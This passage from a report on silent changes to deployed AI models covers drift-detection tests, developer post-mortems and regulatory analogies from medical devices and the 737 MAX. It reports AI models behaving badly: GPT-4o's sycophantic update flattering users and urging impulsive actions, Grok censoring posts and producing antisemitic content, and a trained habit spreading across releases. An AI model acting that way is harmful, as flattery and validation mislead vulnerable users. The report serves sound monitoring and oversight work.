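4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

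If nothing has changed, answers from different sets are as alike as answers from the same set, and D is close to zero.

Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5% and tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They had watermarked some and quantized others. Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely to save money. The median detection rate was 77.4%. The test also had a better than even chance of detecting fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the training data were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

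They then checked 31 endpoints (each being one model as served by one company) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 11 of the 31 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

### Token probabilities and near-ties

Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which contain far more information than the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

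S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples, and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling again gives the p-value.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. When comparing a changed model with an unchanged one, the method gave the changed model the higher reading 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test. However, the method needs probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned.

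*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the text of the answers. The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero, so most prompts always produce the same first token. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied and the answer still varies. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the two answers stops appearing. To find border inputs, the method sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that draw different answers. This search worked on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

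Checking one border input with three requests would be unreliable. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three requests return the same token a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), which looks like a change. The method therefore averages over five border inputs.

### Behavioural fingerprints

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitoring service that looks at short answers to a fixed set of prompts. Every few hours it sends 800 requests and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the new answers and the baseline answers:

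E = 2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within the new set) − (average distance within the baseline set)

The service adds up these distances over all prompts, computes a p-value with a permutation test, and pools the evidence from successive fingerprints. When the pooled evidence passes a threshold, the service records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

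The costs in the table are Chauvin and colleagues' estimates at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Requests per test | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring | Small changes detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | 250 | $146, at 25 requests an hour | Quantization; 42 steps of fine-tuning | Set at 5% in simulations and 1% in the audit |
| Token probabilities | 10 | $0.14, at one request an hour | One step of fine-tuning | Set by the tester; unknown in live use |
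| Border inputs | 15 | $2.20, at 15 requests an hour | One step of fine-tuning | Unknown in live use |
| Fingerprints | 800 | Not reported | Quantization at once; temperature cut from 0.7 to 0.6 after 18 fingerprints | Not reported |

An hourly test at the 5% level would give about 438 false alarms a year, so in live use the probability method raised an alarm only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

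That rule compares each 24-hour period with the one before, so a change spread over several weeks might never trigger it. The fingerprinting service uses a fixed baseline but replaces it after every alarm, so a tester who wants to measure cumulative drift also has to keep the first sample.

### How often deployed models change

In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues tracked token probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to share details, and two other companies did not reply.

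None of the changes occurred on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. These were observed for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so the result is compatible with a rate of about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year. The study included no endpoints run by Anthropic or Google.

The border-input method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. The changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed that one of these changes came from redirecting requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so the rate probably does not apply to the leading developers' main models.

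Evidence about those models comes mainly from researchers who repeated an experiment. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had OpenAI's snapshot "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. In September 2025 the model gave graduates of elite universities €16,950 more on average, and a year later €12,966 more. Across nine such effects, the overall pattern changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). A third run five weeks later showed no further change that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

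*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more dramatic case, in which the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" gave opposite results in May and June 2026 under the same protocol. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but the experiment had only eight runs each month and could not separate a change in the weights from a change in the serving software. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model with a pinned name reasoned before answering in 59% of runs at first and in 100% later. The paper concludes that a model's behavior can change even when its weights are pinned.

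Some apparent drift is ordinary variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots rate the same presidential actions over 25 days. For four of the model settings, ratings 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, but ratings one day apart already differed by most of that amount.

### What the companies promise

Facchini also read the companies' public documents on 29 October 2026. The table covers models in general release.

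| Company | Fixed versions | Stated notice before retirement | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots, but infrastructure changes can alter the output a few times a year | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants | 3 months for "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Google | A stable name can redirect to a newer model | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
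| Anthropic | Fixed weights, but the system around them can change | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 stays until at least 1 September 2027 |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in the GPT-4.1 case. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model or a fixed notice period before a particular model changes. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time.

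A customer who looks only at the model's responses may also miss a replacement. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed the switch in its changelog, but Facchini notes that the responses do not reveal it.

Release notes help only partly. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose after release. Eight kept release notes, but these covered launches and prices much better than changes to existing models. Only two developers flagged changes relevant to safety, and none of the seven with a chatbot disclosed which dated model snapshot the chatbot was running.

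Abraham and Bucknall also found no developer that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its system card. Anthropic came closest, because it names the exact version it tested. Stronger proof is technically possible, at least for hosted models. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can check that the version has not changed.

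### Retired versions as baselines

Once a developer retires a version, outsiders usually can't run new tests on it. Of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, only the GPT-4.1 snapshot was still available through the same route a year later, so Facchini could test it on the same day as its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the other three, the comparison mixes the effect of the new model with a year of other changes.

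Testers can avoid this by running the old and new versions side by side during the notice period and storing the answers. The stored answers remain a usable baseline, but only for the prompts the testers ran.

Another company sometimes keeps a model version running after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Such a copy is an imperfect baseline because the host may use different filters or store the weights at lower precision.

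Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of its models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic can therefore use a retired model as a reference version, but outsiders would need the company to run it for them. If a model's weights are public, anyone can keep a copy.

### From a detected change to a safety finding

The most sensitive methods also flag harmless changes. In December 2025, the fingerprinting service flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. A large change in the answers also doesn't necessarily mean a large change in quality. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues' distance explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services.

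These methods can also miss a change that matters for safety. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter. A filter that acts only on harmful requests would not change the reply to "x", so probability tracking would probably not detect it if a company added, weakened or removed one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, likewise warns that passing the test covers only the sampled answers.

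Chauvin and colleagues suggest using cheap monitoring to decide when to run more thorough tests. For safety, those tests would involve sending harmful requests and judging the answers, as *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* did for successive public releases. Contracts may discourage outsiders from running such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking or have broader bans on competing uses that could cover it.

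Researchers rarely run direct safety tests on the same model name at different times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes one case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. Because the API name is an alias, the result does not show that a fixed snapshot changed.

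The same paper describes how to make such tests more reliable. The tester first measures how much an unchanged model's results vary by chance, then fine-tunes an open model on known amounts of harmful advice and checks that the test detects the change. With 180 questions on each of two kinds of behaviour, the test could detect shifts of a few percentage points.

Drift can also stay hidden when a model reasons before answering. Researchers fine-tuned versions of the small model Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice, up to three quarters of it harmful. With reasoning on, these versions seemed no worse than one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, their answers became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. An outsider who tests only the default setting could therefore miss a change that appears when a company shortens the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Thinking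 in January 2026.

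## Updates that passed review and then went wrong

User complaints, rather than statistical monitoring, revealed most of the well-known faults in updated models. The developers then investigated, and several published post-mortems explaining what had gone wrong and why their reviews had missed it. One of the fullest covers an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was dishonest or bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The chatbot replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

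The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 1.0 point, and each of three changes raises it by 0.4. Any one change alone leaves a net penalty of 0.6 points, but all three together produce a net reward of 0.2, so training now makes the model more flattering.

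OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They also report that staff traced the problem to the weight given to exchanges that users liked. If that one change caused most of the problem, the case is a weaker example of accumulation than OpenAI's longer account suggests.

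Even in OpenAI's longer account, the changes added up within a single update. OpenAI tested the combined model before release, so the only thing missing was a test that measured sycophancy. Cumulative drift builds up across separate releases, so detecting it requires both a good test and the right baseline.

### What each check found

OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it and its researchers were studying related problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

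The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination and deception mainly to track overall progress, so a bad result would not directly stop a launch. It reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products. A model whose only flaw was being too agreeable could therefore pass these checks.

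Expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version, so the warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account implies.

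The last check was an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. They preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. This was weak evidence, because the test partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. More frequent use was also a doubtful sign of quality. In an autumn 2024 study by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but the finding is a reason not to count heavier use in an update's favour.

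OpenAI trusted the trial over its testers. Willison (2025), a software developer who comments on AI, thought this was the biggest mistake. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

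### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI restored the late-March update, which it described as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that update was also too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and programming. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic and annoying. The March release notes, which a user copied into OpenAI's developer forum as *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), had listed only improvements, such as a more intuitive and collaborative model that used fewer emojis.

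The rollback therefore undid the latest update but kept the one before it. OpenAI had used the previous version as a safe baseline without a release test that could show whether it was safe. Two sycophantic updates in a row suggest drift across versions, but OpenAI published no scores showing how sycophancy changed from one GPT-4o version to the next.

The harm also began before the April update. In March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many crises the chatbot caused, but the withdrawn version is unlikely to account for most of them because it was live for only a few days.

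GPT-4o stayed in use much longer. OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after some paying users said they preferred it. OpenAI (2026) set the model's final retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026.

### What became of the promises

In 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Its record since then is mixed. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of its small reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI acted quickly, but only after release. In August 2026, a month after launching GPT-5.6 Sol, it released a new version of that model for ChatGPT even though performance had declined in simulated conversations about self-harm. A trial with real users had shown no such decline, but the decision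 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 pushed back against delusional thinking, and that Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

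OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and this promise is the easiest to check. Its model release notes now describe many small updates, and a voice update in June 2025 came with a list of known faults. But the notes on the four updates to Instant models between February and May 2026 mention no weaknesses in the new behaviour. The June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant is missing from the notes, although OpenAI's separate changelog for API customers lists a new model behind "chat-latest" that month. OpenAI also cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January 2026, but the notes mention this only in an entry from 4 February.

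OpenAI promised to add a test phase with volunteers, but only "in some cases", so the promise is hard to check. It kept another promise, to let users choose among several default personalities, and one of these later caused a different kind of drift.

### Faults in instructions and software

Other post-mortems describe changes to the system around a model. The table compares these changes with the cases where OpenAI retrained the model itself. Times in the last column are measured from the faulty change unless noted otherwise.

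| Case | What changed | Checks that missed it | How it came to light | Time to main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes at once | Automated tests, user trial | Complaints and monitoring | About 4 days |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | New version meant to improve answer length | Not stated | Automated monitoring | Under a week |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that brought back old instructions | Not stated | Users of X | 16 hours, until shutdown |
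| Claude, August 2025 | Request routing and serving software | Benchmarks, safety tests | Complaints | 8 to 30 days |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Several small shifts | Staff use, main product metrics | Complaints | About 6 weeks from model launch to findings |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Default setting, memory handling, system prompt | Code review, automated tests, staff use | Complaints | 4 to 34 days |
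| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Reward for a playful style | Training metrics, standard tests | Complaints and staff reports | About 4 months from first finding to cause |

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In February 2025 an xAI engineer instructed it to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. In May it began to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and promised to control changes to the prompt, publish it and monitor Grok constantly. Users noticed both problems first. Both changes bypassed review, so they are poor evidence about how well review works.

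Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a change to other code on the night of 7 July had unexpectedly added outdated instructions to the ones Grok was using. The new controls covered employees' edits to the prompt, but these instructions came in through the code change. Checking Grok's complete instructions after every code change could have caught them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI credited X's users with helping it identify problems quickly.

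The faults in Claude took longer to find because they were intermittent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes them to infrastructure alone. From 5 August a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

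Meanwhile, a misconfigured server sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third fault made the model occasionally overlook the most likely next token. Anthropic had added a workaround for a rare form of this problem in December 2024, and engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal looked safe given what they knew, but it exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding for months.

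Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. They rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change. Anthropic reported on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes by 12 September. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on the servers that customers use.

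### Several faults that looked like one decline

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another series of complaints, this time about its coding agent, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

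- **Less reasoning (4 March to 7 April):** Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it judged acceptable. It told users about the change, but most kept the new default.
- **Lost memory (26 March to 10 April):** Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things.
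- **Shorter answers (16 to 20 April):** a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. Several weeks of tests found no regression. A broader set of tests, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop.

The lower effort setting and the memory bug overlapped for 12 days. Anthropic added the length limit six days after fixing the memory bug. The three changes also affected different users, so from outside they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The memory bug had gone unnoticed through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

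Anthropic's 2025 promise to test its live servers continuously might not have helped, because the model and the API were working normally. The faults were in Claude Code itself, which tests of the API would not cover. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to measure the effect of each line. It will also have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

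OpenAI's Codex had a less clear-cut decline in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team attributed it to "a combination of shifts in behavior over time" and some smaller problems, not to a single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were so long that the model had to summarise the conversation and start again from its summary, and quality fell with each summary.

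The team looked back over a series of versions, a step that most of the other post-mortems do not describe. It tested every release of the Codex command-line tool since version 0.40 and two months of prompt changes, and found no regression from either. It also noticed that users were connecting more outside tools to Codex. A product can therefore seem to get worse partly because people use it in more demanding ways, which unchanged tests would not show.

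### A habit that grew over several releases

The best documented case of drift across versions is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

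The words became more common again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI then found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward signal for this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words.

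OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was being Nerdy, but the habit spread. During training, goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers mention goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for later training.
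5. The next round of training strengthens the habit.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training and mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

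OpenAI's account shows that a trait can grow over several commercial releases without lowering test scores, which the laboratory experiments on small models could not establish. The loop that strengthened this trait could also strengthen a more dangerous one, though the account does not show that this has happened.

### Looking for slow harm

None of these post-mortems describes serious harm that built up in small steps over several versions. Even GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research arose during the training of a single model.

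The strongest candidate comes from a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) summarises the family's amended complaint, which alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm in steps. According to the complaint, the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI instructed it not to change the subject or quit the conversation, while still forbidding it to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off a new list of disallowed content.

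*News Alert* (2025), a summary from the family's side, describes the February change as replacing a ban on encouraging self-harm with a weaker instruction to "take care in risky situations". However, Ostrovsky reports that the ban remained elsewhere in the same rules. The May 2024 change can also be interpreted in more than one way, because a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis without support. OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment.

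The complaint does not show how the models' answers changed, even if it is right about the rules. *News Alert* reports that the share of Raine's chats with self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April. The rise could reflect a changed model, worsening distress or both. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same long conversations on versions from before and after each change.

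A case like this is hard to recognise while it is happening. A relationship with a chatbot can last for months while the developer replaces the model more than once, so the harm has no obvious link to any one version. The developer may also not measure the problem at first. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without an earlier estimate made the same way, nobody can tell whether that share had risen or fallen.

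Post-mortems are also a biased sample. A sudden fault brings a burst of complaints and gives investigators a date to search around, while a slow one may never prompt an investigation. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that slow harm is rare. Developers sometimes reverse a bad trend, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5 less sycophantic. But OpenAI could trace the goblins over several releases because it could count a word in old answers, and counting a single word can't measure a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

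## Gradual change in medicine, aviation and nuclear power

The post-mortems on chatbots cover only about a year, which is too short to reveal much harm that builds slowly. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants have modified approved designs for decades, and official investigators have studied how some of those changes went wrong.

### A hip with 95 predecessors

In the United States, a company with a new medical device can apply for full premarket approval, which calls for clinical data. There is also a shorter route, named after section 510(k) of the law. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that on this route the company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, meaning that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. This is a marginal claim,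 and the FDA may have cleared the predicate based on another marginal claim.

*Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices* counted 701 hip devices that the FDA cleared through the shorter 510(k) route between 1976 and 1995, without requiring clinical data. Only 34 went through full approval.

The best-known failure is the ASR, a hip implant made by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy, in which a metal ball moved in a metal cup. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predecessors in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) and found 95 different devices. Companies could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so a new hip could resemble one predecessor in its cup and another in its stem. The FDA had never assessed the safety and effectiveness of many of the older devices that companies cited, and surgeons had stopped using some of them because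 of poor clinical results.

DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that on 6 May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to carry out follow-up studies. Australia's national registry, which records joint replacements and repeat operations, had provided an earlier warning. RAPS's *Regulatory Loophole Allowing Unsafe Devices* quotes Ardaugh and colleagues, who wrote that the ASR's high rate of repeat operations became evident in Australia after nine months. The registry compared the ASR with all other conventional hips, so the comparison did not depend on how well the ASR's own predecessors had performed.

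Long chains of predicates are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors. The true numbers are higher, because the public records did not identify the predicates in 128 cases. These chains carry the same risk as bio-creep, with weaker checks. The FDA sets no numerical margin for 510(k) clearance, whereas each new drug in a bio-creep chain must still pass a clinical trial.

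A long chain of predicates does not prove that devices got worse, since many changes are improvements, and Ardaugh and colleagues chose a device that had already failed. But the system offers little protection against a bad predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence shows at most that a device adds no new hazards and works as well as its predicate, so the device can inherit the predicate's flaws. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that its maker has recalled.

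### Counting changes since the last clearance

The FDA has a stricter rule for companies that modify their own devices. A company must submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even for the better. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) tells companies to compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version every time they change it. If the changes since that clearance could together significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company should submit a new 510(k). The FDA already had this rule on cumulative changes in 1997.

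The new submission should also describe the other changes since the last clearance. If a company makes several changes at once, it should assess each one separately and all of them together.

The rule works only between clearances, because each version the FDA clears becomes the new baseline. To get a modified device cleared, the company must show equivalence to a predicate, so small differences can still accumulate along the chain of predicates. The company also decides whether it has reached the threshold, although it must document its reasons and FDA inspectors can ask to see them.

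Stricter triggers create more work, and industry has resisted them. Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes* (2017) recounts that companies objected that the FDA's 2011 draft guidance would greatly increase the number of submissions. In 2012, Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the draft by law.

### Approving changes in advance

A company that retrains its software often could face a new submission after every significant update. For devices that use AI, the FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the company includes the plan in its application for the device and can later make the changes that the FDA has authorised without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024, and Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, reports a further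 final version on 18 August 2025. As Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The method for developing, validating and implementing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

The agency wants the third part to cover the combined effect of all the changes as well as the effect of each one. A plan for the chatbot in the first section might allow monthly retraining on new conversations as long as the biology score stays below its threshold and the refusal rate stays within 1 point of version 1's rate, rather than last month's.

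A plan covers only changes that the company can foresee, so it works better for software that reads X-rays than for a general-purpose model, which may gain abilities its developer did not plan.

### The twelfth version of the 737

An airliner needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of its design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. It approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of that aircraft, in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate.

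The FAA's Changed Product Rule governs such amendments. The manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and the parts those changes affect, meet the safety rules, but it does not have to reassess the rest. In principle the latest rules apply to the changed parts, but the manufacturer can ask for an exception if complying would be impractical or add little safety.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous generation. One exception let Boeing leave out a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, which had been common in newly certified airliners since 1982. Boeing argued that the cost of adding it was out of proportion to the gain in safety. Each exception may be reasonable on its own, but it also keeps an old part of the design in service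 for another generation.

After two MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA asked a panel of experts from US agencies and nine foreign authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, which was "effective for addressing discrete changes" but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems worked together.

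For example, the rule did not require a fresh assessment of the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because Boeing had not changed them from the previous generation and none of the new systems affected them. But one of the new systems depended on them. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine the parts that could affect a change.

### How MCAS grew

The new system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. An earlier version of MCAS, used on a Boeing military tanker, took readings from at least two angle sensors and moved the stabiliser only once each time it activated. The MAX version relied on one sensor and could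 activate repeatedly.

In the first MAX design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe it as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) explains that the FAA concentrated on features it considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear.

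Test pilots later found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, two Boeing managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as the earlier version. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

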